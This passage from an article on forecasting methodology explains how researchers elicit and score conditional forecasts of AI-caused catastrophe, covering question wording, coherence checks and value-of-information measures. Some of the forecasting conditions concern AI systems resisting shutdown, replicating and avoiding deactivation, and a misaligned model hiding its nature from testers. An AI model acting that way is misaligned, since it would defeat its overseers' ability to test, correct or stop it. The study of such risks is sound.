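("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) Learning the answer to even the superforecasters' best question would, on average, remove only about a sixteenth of their uncertainty about extinction.

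To test whether the interviews produced more informative questions, the team compared 13 of them with ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Two of the platform questions, on whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether AI will generate a full-length film, scored 0.00% for informativeness.

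This partly compares questions designed for a purpose with questions that people on forecasting platforms chose because they found them interesting. Few of those people are looking for signs of extinction, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. The selection was also uneven, because most of the interview questions had gone through a screening in which the same eight superforecasters took part, while the platform questions were chosen mainly for their popularity.

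Single raters also had a large influence. One superforecaster gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. On those numbers, half of the extinction risk this person forecast lies in worlds where that event happens by 2030. The answer scored 25% of the maximum, and without it the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The average for all the 2030 interview questions would drop by more than a third, but they would still score higher than the platform questions. The top-scoring question, on mass deaths, also ranks first because of one rater's strong opinion. No difference between individual questions in the main ratings was statistically significant, so the order within the table could easily change with other raters.

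The ratings weren't stable either. For questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between the one-minute and 20-minute scores was only 0.03. All the superforecasters who rated the revenue question in the quick round scored it at zero, yet it came second among the 2030 questions in the longer round. The rater who later gave administrative disempowerment 25% had first given it 1.8%. Two months passed between the rounds, and the team reworded some questions, but this explains only part of the change. The correlation for the later questions was 0.99, probably because one or two very high ratings stayed high, since the correlations for most individual questions were between 0.1 and 0.4.

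The nine-to-one result also comes entirely from skeptics. The concerned experts rated only two platform questions and ranked one of them, the exam question, third of the 13 they saw. Only four to six experts answered each question, so this evidence is weak as well. Still, it suggests that a worried person may learn a good deal from the answer to a popular question about capabilities, even if a skeptic learns almost nothing.

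### What each side wanted to know

The superforecasters learned most from concrete harm, such as deaths or people losing access to their money. The experts put more weight on whether alignment had succeeded and on what AI could do. In the interviews, 15 of the 21 experts named a sign related to alignment, and ten named a concrete harm. Two conditions were fairly informative to both groups: administrative disempowerment, which both ranked first among the 2030 questions, and the shutdown of a power-seeking system.

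The groups differed most over the absence of aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. Under that condition, the experts' estimates of extinction risk rose by half on average, while the superforecasters' fell by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of *aligned* AGI to mean that there was probably no AGI at all, which would make the world safer. The experts may have imagined unaligned AGI. If so, the two groups were conditioning on different worlds, and we can learn little from the gap between their answers about how they would respond to the same event.

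The experts also expected to learn far more from questions about 2050 to 2070 (5.9% of the maximum on average) than from those about 2030 (0.63%). That difference remained when the team removed any single question or respondent. The superforecasters' averages for the two periods were close, at 1.5% and 1.2%. The experts' pattern is discouraging for a government that hopes to have the argument settled by 2030.

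The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with administrative disempowerment as without it. This puzzled a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, since a warning shot might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those who did may not expect this particular kind of incident to prompt a useful response. Concerned participants in the 2023 study, many of them the same people, expected *lower* risk after a series of warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. "Warning shot" is too broad a category to serve as a condition, since the kind of harm can determine whether people raise or lower their forecasts.

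It is hard to say how much of this would hold up in a larger study. The raters were either worried experts or skeptical superforecasters, so the design can't separate the effects of worry and expertise. The amount of work would also put off most organizations. After 24 interviews had been held and 75 questions written, each superforecaster had 23 questions to rate at 20 minutes each, which is more than seven hours of work. Experts were happy to talk for an hour but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two finished questions.

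### Networks, conditional pairs and language models

A conditional tree is a simple kind of *Bayesian network*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines such a network as one whose nodes represent events or states and whose arcs represent conditional dependencies between them. A full network can show one event contributing to several paths to disaster, which a single path of worsening news can't, but it needs more probabilities. An event that depends directly on two others needs four, one for each combination of those two happening or not. Ten such events need up to 40, which is a lot to ask of someone in an hour. McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees learned the basics of a conditional tree in about ten minutes.

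Researchers have mapped AI risk in similar ways for a decade. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees, which show the combinations of failures that could lead to disaster, and based their structure on the published literature. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) later mapped many of the hypotheses in the debate and the links between them, using software that can also hold probabilities. Interviewers can search a map like this for conditions that an interviewee might forget. But the map covers arguments already in circulation, and even a prominent one may not be what would change a given person's mind.

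A network built to estimate total risk may also be unable to provide the conditional probabilities this test needs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a network that gives the overall probability of a successful attack but has too few parameters to give the probability that one stage succeeds if another does. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes Bayesian networks as promising where paths to disaster overlap, but leaves ways of eliciting and debating their starting probabilities to future research.

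Forecasting platforms offer a method that takes much less work. On Metaculus, a *conditional pair* joins a yes-or-no "parent" question to a "child" question, and forecasters answer the child twice, once supposing that the parent resolves yes and once that it resolves no. The child can also be a number or a date, such as when people will reach Mars. Forecasters therefore give P(U|not-C) directly, so it doesn't have to be calculated from other answers. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a public series that pairs the extinction question with four of the most informative conditions from the case study. It could bring in many more forecasters than the institute's eight, though somebody still has to think of the parent questions. To study disagreement, a researcher would also need each person's answers, because the community forecast averages them together.

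Language models can now do much of that drafting. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a system that reads research papers and writes forecasting questions about them. One model proposes questions for each passage, and others score them for uncertainty and for whether public sources could settle them. Further models then try to break each question by looking for odd cases in which it would fail, and either repair or discard it. The system drafted more than 300 questions from six sources on subjects such as cybersecurity and the automation of AI research, and kept 16. A typical run costs $15 to $30, far less than two dozen expert interviews.

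But the system's priority score combines importance, neglect, tractability and three measures of urgency. It doesn't include how far an answer would move a forecast of a distant catastrophe, so a question could score well and still be useless as a condition. There is slight evidence that models can also write informative conditions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* reports a session at a 2023 forecasting event where half the room wrote conditions for hard long-range questions, such as what share of married couples worldwide will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged the conditions by forecasting, without knowing which came from people and which from a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the task. On average, the model's conditions came out as more informative. The test was tiny, used a model that is now very old, and wasn't about AI risk.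 For now, it is probably sensible to let models draft and check a long list of conditions, and to use the experts' hour for choosing among them. The people whose disagreement is under study still have to provide the ratings.

### When two people divide the world differently

All these methods can end in a shared list of conditions that everybody answers. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* objects that people who disagree often think in different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to understand a subject. Two events may be nearly the same to one person and quite separate to another. In the post's example, Arjun thinks in terms of "institutional competence", which shows in every crisis, while Bernice judges the government's effectiveness in each crisis separately.

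A list can miss this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the two conditions are that governments mishandle a large AI-assisted cyberattack and that they mishandle an AI-assisted epidemic. Arjun and Bernice both give each failure a 20% chance. Both put the chance of the catastrophe at 10% if a given failure occurs and 1% if that failure doesn't, which makes 2.8% overall. They therefore give the same answers when asked about one condition at a time.

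But Arjun thinks the two failures will happen together or not at all, and Bernice thinks they are independent. If both happen, Arjun's forecast will be 10%, but Bernice's could be 34%, because for her a double failure is rare and much more alarming. (Hers would be 4% after a single failure and 0.25% after none.) Their forecasts agree now but will diverge if both failures happen, and no question about a single condition could have revealed this. The survey of sixteen combinations would have revealed it, but only if it included both failures.

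The interviews avoid the problem at first because each interviewee builds a tree from their own concepts. It returns when the team pools the trees, rewords the events and gives the results to other people. The opposite reactions to the absence of aligned AGI seem to be an example.

The post's remedy is to compare whole models. Arjun and Bernice would each build a tree and then put their own probabilities on the other's. They could see whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much each event matters, or how correlated the events are. Either might also find an event in the other's tree that they had never considered, and add it to their own. The 2023 trial tested only who wrote better conditions, so there is no evidence yet on how well such an exchange works. It would also take a lot of work for a whole group. If 24 interviewees each answered every other person's tree, they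 would produce 552 sets of forecasts, so a researcher would have to pick a few pairs, perhaps those whose overall forecasts are furthest apart.

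## Wording the questions and collecting the forecasts

To turn a list of conditions into a questionnaire, researchers have to decide what forecasters should assume when asked to suppose that a condition C happens, which events count as C, and which probabilities to ask for. These choices can change the answers a great deal. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe after a series of AI disasters was 37% in one round and 17% in another, although the wording was nearly the same.

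### Learning that C happened, or making it happen

Rosenberg and colleagues began their prompt with "Conditional on this question resolving positively (by 2030)" and then asked for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. They acknowledge that participants could understand this wording in two ways. On the *evidential* reading, the participant learns that the condition was met and takes into account everything this reveals about the world in 2030. On the *causal* reading, something causes the condition to be met while all else stays equal, and the participant estimates the effect.

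Their example is a set of US regulations on AI. The rules might lower the risk, but the government may pass them only because AI has become alarming, so their passage could still be bad news. Here are invented numbers for one forecaster:

| The years to 2030 | Chance | Regulation passes | Catastrophe with regulation | Catastrophe without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 30% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
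| Calm | 70% | 20% | 2% | 4% |

Regulation lowers the risk in both rows. But it passes mostly in alarming worlds, so the forecaster would raise the estimate to 13.4% on learning that it had passed and lower it to 6.5% on learning that it hadn't. The causal answers are in the opposite order, with a risk of 7.4% if regulation passed in every world, alarming or not, and 11.8% if it were blocked in every world.

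The test is about what people would conclude from news, so it requires the evidential answers. The arithmetic also requires them, because this forecaster's overall estimate of 9.1% is the weighted average of 13.4% and 6.5%, not of the two causal figures. If the forecaster misread the prompt and gave the causal 7.4% as P(U|C), the researcher would calculate 10.2% for P(U|not-C) and report that regulation would reassure this person. The numbers would look coherent, but they would describe neither the forecaster's reaction to the news nor their view of what regulation does.

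Rosenberg and colleagues believe, based on the participants' written reasons, that most participants gave evidential answers. One concerned participant, Xander (all the names are aliases), said that a year of economic growth above 15% would lower their estimate to about 25%, because it would mean that humanity had built very powerful AI and survived the year. Xander wasn't claiming that growth itself reduces the risk. For the same reason, the concerned group's medians don't measure how much a package of AI policies would help, even though the median was 18% if the US government adopts the package and 28% if it doesn't.

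The same ambiguity has divided people who work on conditional prediction markets. In such a market, traders bet on U and get their money back unless C occurs, so the price should approach P(U|C). The economist Robin Hanson proposed that governments choose policies by comparing these prices. Critics object that the prices reflect what a decision reveals as well as what it causes. Traders who shared the forecaster's views would price catastrophe at 13.4% with regulation and 6.5% without, and a government that followed the prices would reject a policy that lowers the risk in every case. Defenders reply that the distortion arises only when the decision will reveal something traders don't yet know. It disappears if traders already have the information the government will act on, or if the government sometimes decides by lottery and only the bets on those occasions count. With a lottery, the prices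 here would be 7.4% with regulation and 11.8% without. But it is hard to imagine a government deciding on national regulation by lottery, and nobody can use a lottery to determine whether an AI system causes a disaster.

Researchers can avoid most of the confusion by setting the question on a specific future date: "It is January 1, 2031, and you learn that C occurred. What probability do you now give to U?" If they also want to know what effect people think a policy would have, they should ask that separately.

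Even when a forecaster clearly treats a condition as evidence, its effects on the forecast can cancel out. The concerned participant Riley said that a finding that AI systems could replicate themselves would make a good policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer. Riley didn't know how the two would balance. If Riley's forecast were the same with or without the finding, that wouldn't mean the finding was irrelevant, so the questionnaire should leave room for a sentence of explanation.

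### Which events count as C

One condition in the 2023 study was a warning shot, meaning that by 2030 an AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days. The numbers are exact, but "causes" could cover a terrorist who designs a virus with AI's help, a military drone, or a system that nobody was directing.

A second condition, "escalating warning shots", required two events. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, had to kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. Rosenberg and colleagues clarified the question in May 2023. AI drones in the war in Ukraine wouldn't count, since similar violence could have happened without AI, but a terrorist's much more dangerous AI-assisted bioweapon would. More than 80% of a panel of researchers had to believe the event would have stayed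 below the thresholds without AI developments after 2022. Falls in a company's market value didn't count as damage.

The condition still covers a wide range of events. An AI fault that grounded airlines for a few days might do $1 billion of damage without killing anyone, and would satisfy the first half of the condition just as 10,000 deaths would. The three-day limit also seems to apply only to the damage, so the deaths could accumulate over months.

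Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with the suggestion that forecasters fill such gaps with what they already expect. When told that an AI has resisted shutdown, a worried person may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while an unworried one may picture a minor incident that only technically meets the criteria.

This can make an empirical disagreement look like a difference in outlook. Suppose Helen and Ivan agree that the risk of catastrophe would be 2% after a minor incident of this kind and 30% after a serious one. Helen thinks a "yes" would mean a serious incident three times out of four, so her P(U|C) is 23%. Ivan thinks it would mean a serious one only one time in 20, so his is 3.4%. In the decomposition, this difference would count as a disagreement about what C would mean. But Helen and Ivan would assign the same risk after any actual incident, and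 they disagree only about which kind to expect.

Question writers can address this by splitting C into a minor and a serious version and asking about each. Helen and Ivan would then give the same conditional forecasts, but the questionnaire would be longer and its events less likely. Rosenberg and colleagues expect better definitions to reduce the problem but not remove it, since any category will contain milder and worse cases.

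Participants' comments on another condition show how differently people can interpret a "yes". The condition was that by the end of 2030 METR or a similar project concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Avoiding deactivation could mean renting servers from several companies and starting a new copy whenever one goes down, or it could mean breaking into secured data centers, which is much harder.

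Kim, a skeptic, would go from 0.02% to 5% if the result were "real" but said that a lot depended on whether a model had only passed some researchers' toy threshold. Ume, a concerned participant, would go from 60% down to 3%. Ume thought that a misaligned system strong enough to pass might well cause a catastrophe instead of revealing itself, so a positive result would probably come from an aligned system cooperating with its testers. Blake, another skeptic, pointed out that the condition includes behavior that evaluators provoke in a test, and gave a far lower probability to a model doing these things unprompted. A researcher interested in both the finding and the unprompted behavior should ask about them separately.

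A question's detailed rules can also determine whether a condition raises or lowers a forecaster's estimate of risk. For the condition that world output grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070, the rules excluded production by AI "not under the control of humans". Because of this exclusion, Stella, a concerned participant, reasoned that a "yes" would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. Stella gave a 1% risk of catastrophe if the growth occurred and 19.8% if it didn't. Vincent, also in the concerned group, took such growth as a sign that dangerous AI was near, and gave 60% if it occurred and 13.9% if it didn't.

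Someone also has to judge whether C occurred, and the choice of judge can become part of the condition. For "a solution to the alignment problem in principle", the study left the decision to experts chosen by the concerned side. The median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 2% if those experts announced a solution, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. The skeptics may have thought alignment unimportant, or may not have trusted the experts. For ambiguous cases of AI regulation, the study provided for a panel with equal numbers of forecasters recommended by each side, which seems better.

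Deadlines also need careful wording. The study's questions variously used "by 2030", "by January 1, 2030" and "by December 31, 2030". If some participants take "by 2030" to include that year and others don't, they are forecasting over different periods.

Making a question precise doesn't help if the precise version misses what people care about. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their goals. But when Rosenberg and colleagues turned this into a question about "at least four peer-reviewed examples", the median person on each side learned nothing from it. Ume, a concerned participant, thought such examples were too easy to produce. Wesley, another concerned participant, called their own forecast "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who was judging and what counted.

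### Calculating the fourth number or asking for it

Calculating P(U|not-C) from P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) saves asking forecasters a fourth question. For example, forecasts of 20% for U, 35% for C and 28% for U given C yield 15.7%. But the formula divides by P(not-C), so it can magnify small errors in the forecasts.

The median concerned participant put an 80% chance on the US government requiring tests of AI systems before deployment. At that probability, each percentage point of error in P(U) moves the calculated figure by five points. Someone who says 20% overall and 21% if the tests become law gets a calculated 16% for the case where they don't. If that person's real overall estimate was 22% and they rounded it to 20%, the figure should be 26%. The rounding makes it look as if the tests becoming law would raise their forecast, when it would actually lower it.

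The starting forecast can also go out of date. Rosenberg and colleagues used a starting forecast of 22.9% to calculate that Yael, a concerned participant, would be at 19.4% if METR made no such finding. The only participant who started at 22.9% ended the project at 17.5%. If Yael's forecast had already fallen to 17.5% by the time of the conditional forecast, the correct figure would be 11.5%. The safest approach is to ask for P(U) again in the same sitting as the conditional forecasts.

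The calculated value is sometimes impossible. It falls below zero when the worlds with C contribute more than P(U), and it can also exceed 100%. If someone gives U a 50% chance, C a 90% chance and U a 40% chance if C occurs, the worlds with C contribute 36 of the 50 percentage points. The other 14 would have to come from the 10% of worlds without C, which would require a probability of 140% for U there.

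When participants in 2023 gave incoherent answers, the researchers asked them to revise. Six of the 647 sets of answers stayed incoherent, and the researchers dropped them, along with seven that implied exactly 0% or 100%. Four of the 13 dropped sets were about one condition, that in 2030 the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more. This question is easy to get wrong because a forecaster's current estimate limits how likely they can coherently think a large increase in it is. If a skeptic at 0.1% gives the condition a 5% chance and would then follow the superforecasters to 5%, those answers imply an overall risk of at least 0.25%, which contradicts the 0.1%.

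Rosenberg and colleagues take the 2% failure rate as consistent with competent people making a few slips, though they admit that random answers would sometimes pass. Random answers would pass half the time. For any P(C) and P(U|C), the coherent values of P(U) span a range as wide as P(not-C), which averages 50% if P(C) is picked at random. When P(C) is 10%, nine random answers in ten are coherent. The check is strict only for people with very low forecasts, and even for them it catches only conditional forecasts that are too high.

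Asking for P(U|not-C) directly gives a better check. Suppose the person who said 20%, 35% and 28% also says 10% for the case where C doesn't occur. Weighted by their probabilities, the two branches add up to 16.3% instead of 20%. The researcher should show the person this mismatch and let them decide what to change, since the error could be in any of the four numbers. A statistical adjustment would make the figures add up, but the researcher wouldn't learn which one the person believed least.

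Some errors will still go unnoticed with four numbers. If the forecaster in the regulation example gave the causal answer for both branches, the sum would be 10.1%, compared with an overall estimate of 9.1%, and most researchers would attribute the difference to rounding.

### Reversed conditionals and very small probabilities

Forecasters can easily answer a conditional question backwards. Asked how likely a catastrophe is if there is a warning shot, they may instead estimate how likely it is that a catastrophe would be preceded by a warning shot. A forecaster with the skeptical group's median numbers for the single warning shot would give 0.1% for U, 3% for C and 0.25% for U if C occurs. By Bayes' rule, this forecaster's probability of C given U is 3% × 0.25% / 0.1%, or 7.5%. Giving that figure by mistake would overstate P(U|C) thirtyfold, but the coherence check would catch the error,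 because 3% of 7.5% is more than the 0.1% for U.

With the concerned group's medians (25%, 17% and 32%), the reversed figure is about 22%. It passes the check, but it wrongly suggests that the forecaster finds a warning shot slightly reassuring rather than alarming.

Very small probabilities cause their own problems. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended giving forecasters practice with probabilities below 1% before asking them about extinction. They also warned that the answer options must let people distinguish finely between such small probabilities.

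In the 2023 study, one skeptic meant to enter one in a million and entered one in ten million. The study's tables give this starting forecast as 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion. One in ten million is 0.0000001 as a decimal, so someone probably added a percent sign without converting the number. Another skeptic, after several revisions, reported "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes". In forecasts this small, an error of two zeroes has almost no effect on a group average but a large effect on any measure that uses ratios or logarithms. A form that displays "1 in 10,000,000" next to the percentage and asks for confirmation would prevent some of these mistakes.

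The format of a question can change a forecast just as much. One participant gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe when asked directly, but a series of questions that broke the risk into steps produced about a hundredth of that. The participant said they had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, and then settled on 0.1%, much closer to the direct answer. It isn't obvious that either the direct or the stepwise estimate is right.

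Breaking the question into steps also favors one side. Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that skeptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. Five steps at 50% each give a 3% chance of extinction if all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, and a 97% chance if all five must go right for it to survive. Researchers who use steps should try both lists on the same people, or at least give everyone the same list.

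### Ten minutes or an hour

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about 33 conditions in quick rounds, recommending about ten minutes for each, and about four in depth, for about an hour each. Three of the four had close counterparts in the quick rounds. The table gives the group medians, with the ten-minute figure before the one-hour figure:

| Condition and group | P(C) | U if C occurs | U if C does not occur |
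|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots, concerned | 9%, then 5% | 37%, then 17% | 23.3%, then 23.4% |
| Escalating warning shots, skeptical | 0.20%, then 0.25% | 0.32%, then 1.30% | 0.10% both times |
| METR finding, concerned | 40%, then 25% | 20%, then 25% | 12%, then 22.8% |
| METR finding, skeptical | 1% both times | 0.25%, then 1% | 0.15%, then 0.10% |
| US AI policies, concerned | 65%, then 36% | 20%, then 18% | 22.9%, then 27.8% |
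| US AI policies, skeptical | 15%, then 50% | 0.10% both times | 0.10%, then 0.14% |

After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected escalating warning shots to raise their forecast of catastrophe, but after an hour they expected the same disasters to lower it. The skeptics moved the other way, and their forecast of catastrophe after such events rose fourfold. The quick round alone would have suggested that these events would make both groups more worried.

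The coherence check couldn't have revealed the problem. If someone puts P(U) at 25% and gives C a 5% chance, a P(U|C) of 37% implies a 24.4% chance of U if C doesn't occur, and a P(U|C) of 17% implies 25.4%. Both sets of answers are coherent. When C is unlikely, a person's other answers put almost no limit on the conditional forecast, so that forecast most needs a second look.

Forecasts on the policy question were also unstable. The quick version required the US government to implement four of 12 proposed policies, and the longer version required five. That should have made C less likely, unless participants gave a lot of weight to the longer version's deadline, which may have been up to a year later. The concerned group's median fell from 65% to 36%, but the skeptics' rose from 15% to 50%, so the skeptics ended up thinking regulation more likely than the concerned group did.

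The extra 50 minutes may not have caused all of this. The clarifications to the warning-shot question came in May, and participants kept arguing with each other throughout. Outside the study, governments and the public were reacting to GPT-4. An hour also gives a worried person time to think of a second scenario, in which the disasters frighten governments into acting.

The two medians being compared may also come from different sets of people. The study collected 647 of a possible 814 sets of forecasts from 22 participants on 37 questions. All 22 answered the one-hour question about METR, but only nine of the 11 skeptics answered a quick question about alignment researchers changing their minds. In a group of 11, the median is one person's answer, and in the concerned group individual forecasts of catastrophe after escalating warning shots ranged from 6% to 90%. If a few people near the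 middle of such a range didn't answer, the median could move a long way. The study's data are public, so anyone can limit the comparison to people who answered both versions.

A new study could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to ten minutes or an hour with identical wording, and by repeating some questions unchanged after a week. Until someone does that, it seems unwise to rely on the direction of a group's answer to any condition it has considered only once. No one has proved that the one-hour answers are better, but a quick round may eliminate conditions that would have mattered, as the unstable one-minute ratings in the conditional-tree study suggest.

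### Rewarding answers that nobody can score

Forecasting tournaments usually pay for accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Organizers can't pay for accuracy on a conditional forecast of catastrophe by 2100, because the forecast is void if C doesn't occur and the answer is still decades away if it does. Rosenberg and colleagues instead paid their participants by the hour.

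Even scoring the forecasts in 2100 would give people who think the risk is very low almost no reason to report it accurately. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1% but reports 1%, a tenfold error, can expect their Brier score to be only 0.00008 worse. Someone who believes 20% but reports 30% can expect theirs to be 0.01 worse, more than a hundred times as much.

Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring* for questions like these. The organizers randomly assign very accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organizers can score these predictions the next day. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes's thought experiment about a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. Advocates of reciprocal scoring hope each team will reason that, because the other team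 is able and is working hard on the question, the best guess about its answer is the best guess about the truth.

That reasoning holds only under the right rules, because if everyone expects everyone else to name a round number, naming it is each forecaster's best move. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive, so that careful work is the only stable strategy. They also advise treating the scores warily until they have shown statistical value, for instance by predicting events that people can check. They say that skill at predicting other forecasters is highly correlated with skill at predicting events on short-range questions, but nobody can yet know whether this is also true of questions about 2100. Reciprocal scoring will also reward both teams for any mistake they share.

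The method has a further drawback for a study of disagreement, because it pays people to report someone else's view. One concerned participant started at 60%, while the group's median was 25%. If this person were paid to match another concerned team, their best answer would be 25%, and if they were paid to match the skeptics, it would be 0.1%. In both cases the researcher would not learn the participant's own forecast, which the study was meant to collect.

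Participants have to give their own forecasts and predict the other side's as separate tasks. They can give their own without a prize, then earn one for predicting the other side's medians for P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not-C). These predictions would also test how well each side understands the other, more strictly than a summary of its arguments would. A concerned participant may be able to explain why skeptics doubt AI risk without knowing that, after thinking for an hour, skeptics quadruple their forecast of catastrophe after a disaster.

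Lazy guessing is a particular danger with conditional forecasts because the easiest answer is to repeat P(U) for both branches. A team that expects the other side to do this will predict it. The resulting forecasts would look just like evidence that C wouldn't change anybody's mind. A researcher can guard against this by including a few conditions that should obviously change everyone's forecast, such as an AI-caused disaster that kills half of humanity, and checking who still gives the same probability for both branches.

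## Measuring how much a condition matters

After collecting the forecasts, the researcher needs to work out which conditions matter most. The size of the update is a poor measure by itself, because people often update most on events they consider almost impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute uses two scores that also take the probability of C into account. *Value of information* (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn about U from finding out whether C occurred. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) compares two people's current disagreement about U with the disagreement expected after they find out whether C occurred.

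### Value of information

VOI is based on the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. All logarithms here are base 10. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance scores −0.70 if it happens and −0.10 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores zero.

If the right probability on the evidence is p, a person who says q instead should expect a worse score. The expected loss is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

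KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

*Information theory workshop 3*, a tutorial that covers disease forecasting, informally describes this quantity as a measure of discrepancy. It is zero when p and q are equal and increases as they become more different.

After finding out about C, a person has a new forecast that they consider better than the old one. The KL divergence between the two is what they would expect to lose by keeping the old one. VOI averages this loss over the two possible answers:

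VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × KL(P(U|not-C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues apply it to the person who gives U a 20% chance, C a 35% chance, and U a 28% chance if C occurs. These forecasts imply a 15.7% chance of U if C doesn't occur. If C occurs, the chance of U rises from 20% to 28%, and the divergence is 0.28 × log(1.4) + 0.72 × log(0.9), or 0.00797. If C doesn't occur, it falls to 15.7%, and the same formula gives 0.00267. The average of the two divergences, weighted by 35% and 65%, is 0.0045.

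Information theorists know this quantity as the *mutual information* of U and C. Its usual definition takes the four possible combinations (U or not-U, with C or not-C) and compares each one's probability with what it would be if U and C were independent:

the sum, over the four combinations, of P(u and c) × log[P(u and c) / (P(u) × P(c))]

Since P(u and c) equals P(c) × P(u|c), P(c) cancels inside the logarithm and leaves P(u|c)/P(u). Grouping the four terms by whether C occurred then gives the VOI formula. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* includes code that calculates VOI this way. A comment in the code gives the unit as bits, but bits require base-2 logarithms and the code uses base 10. A VOI of 0.0045 in base 10 is about 0.015 bits, so scores from different programs are directly comparable only if the programs use the same base.

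The code also accepts inconsistent forecasts. If someone gives U a 10% chance overall but a 13% chance whether or not C occurs, the code returns a VOI of 0.002, even though they expect to learn nothing from finding out about C. The researcher therefore has to resolve any inconsistency before calculating VOI.

Unlikely conditions score low even if they would be decisive. If someone gives the catastrophe, U, a 25% chance and C a 1% chance, and thinks C would make U certain, then the VOI of C is 0.006. That is 2.5% of what they would learn from knowing whether U happens.

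### Percent of maximum

No condition can tell a person more about U than U itself. Putting U in place of C in the VOI formula gives the highest score a person can get:

maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not-U) × log P(not-U)

This is the *entropy* of P(U), the standard measure of how uncertain someone is about a yes-or-no question. When P(U) is 20%, the entropy is 0.217. *Percent of maximum* (POM) divides VOI by the entropy, so the condition in the example has a POM of 0.0045/0.217, or 2.08%. The person expects a log score of −0.217 today, about −0.213 after learning whether C occurred, and zero after learning whether U occurred, so learning about C provides 2.08% of the possible improvement.

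Dividing VOI by its maximum corrects for how certain people are to begin with. The maximum is about 0.0034 for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 0.24 for someone who puts it at 25%, some 70 times as much. On raw VOI, almost any condition would therefore look more important to the concerned group than to the skeptics. In the 2023 study, the top 2030 condition had a median VOI of 0.0064 for the concerned group and 0.00016 for the skeptics, a fortyfold difference. As percentages of the maximum, the two scores were 2.43% and 1.15%. But the correction also hides the size of the change people expect in their probability of catastrophe, which may differ greatly between two people with the same POM.

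POM figures look small partly because information grows roughly with the square of the update. Halving a modest update cuts the VOI to about a quarter. The person at 20% expects the condition to move their forecast by 5.6 percentage points on average, and learning U itself would move it by 32. On that measure the condition achieves 17.5% of the maximum, not 2%. Rosenberg and colleagues give two other examples, each with a condition that is 20% likely:

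- Someone at 25% would fall to 6.2% if the condition occurs and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. This scores about 5%.
- Someone at 1% would rise to 3.37% or fall to 0.41%. This scores between 9% and 10%.

Most people would call a fall from 25% to 6.2% a major change of mind, so a POM of 5% doesn't mean a condition is trivial.

POM can also be read as the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer removes, but only on average. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly equate the divergence for a positive answer with the fall in entropy after that answer. In the example, a person who learns that C occurred becomes less sure, and entropy rises from 0.217 to 0.258, because 28% is closer to even odds than 20%. Entropy falls to 0.189 if C doesn't occur, and the reduction of 0.0045 is the average over the two outcomes.

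A group's median POM can't be calculated from its median VOI. The skeptics' median VOI for the METR finding was 0.00000076. Dividing that by the maximum VOI for someone at 0.1% gives 0.02%, but the study's median POM for skeptics is 0.90%. Both percentages are correct. They differ because the researchers calculated each person's POM separately, and the skeptic with the median VOI wasn't the one with the median POM.

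Rosenberg and colleagues also measure how much one side expects the *other* to learn. They weight a skeptic's divergences by a concerned participant's P(C) instead of the skeptic's own. The skeptics' median score for the METR finding then rises about 120-fold, to 0.000091, because the concerned group thinks the finding is much more likely. This score is no longer mutual information, because the skeptic's two conditional forecasts don't average to the skeptic's P(U) when weighted by someone else's P(C). The researchers see such differences as an opportunity to bet that the other side will be more surprised than it expects.

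### Value of discrimination

VOD needs a measure of how far apart two people are. If one gives U probability a and the other b, the institute asks what the first would gain in expected log score by switching to b if b is right, and what the second would gain by switching to a if a is right. The disagreement is the sum:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

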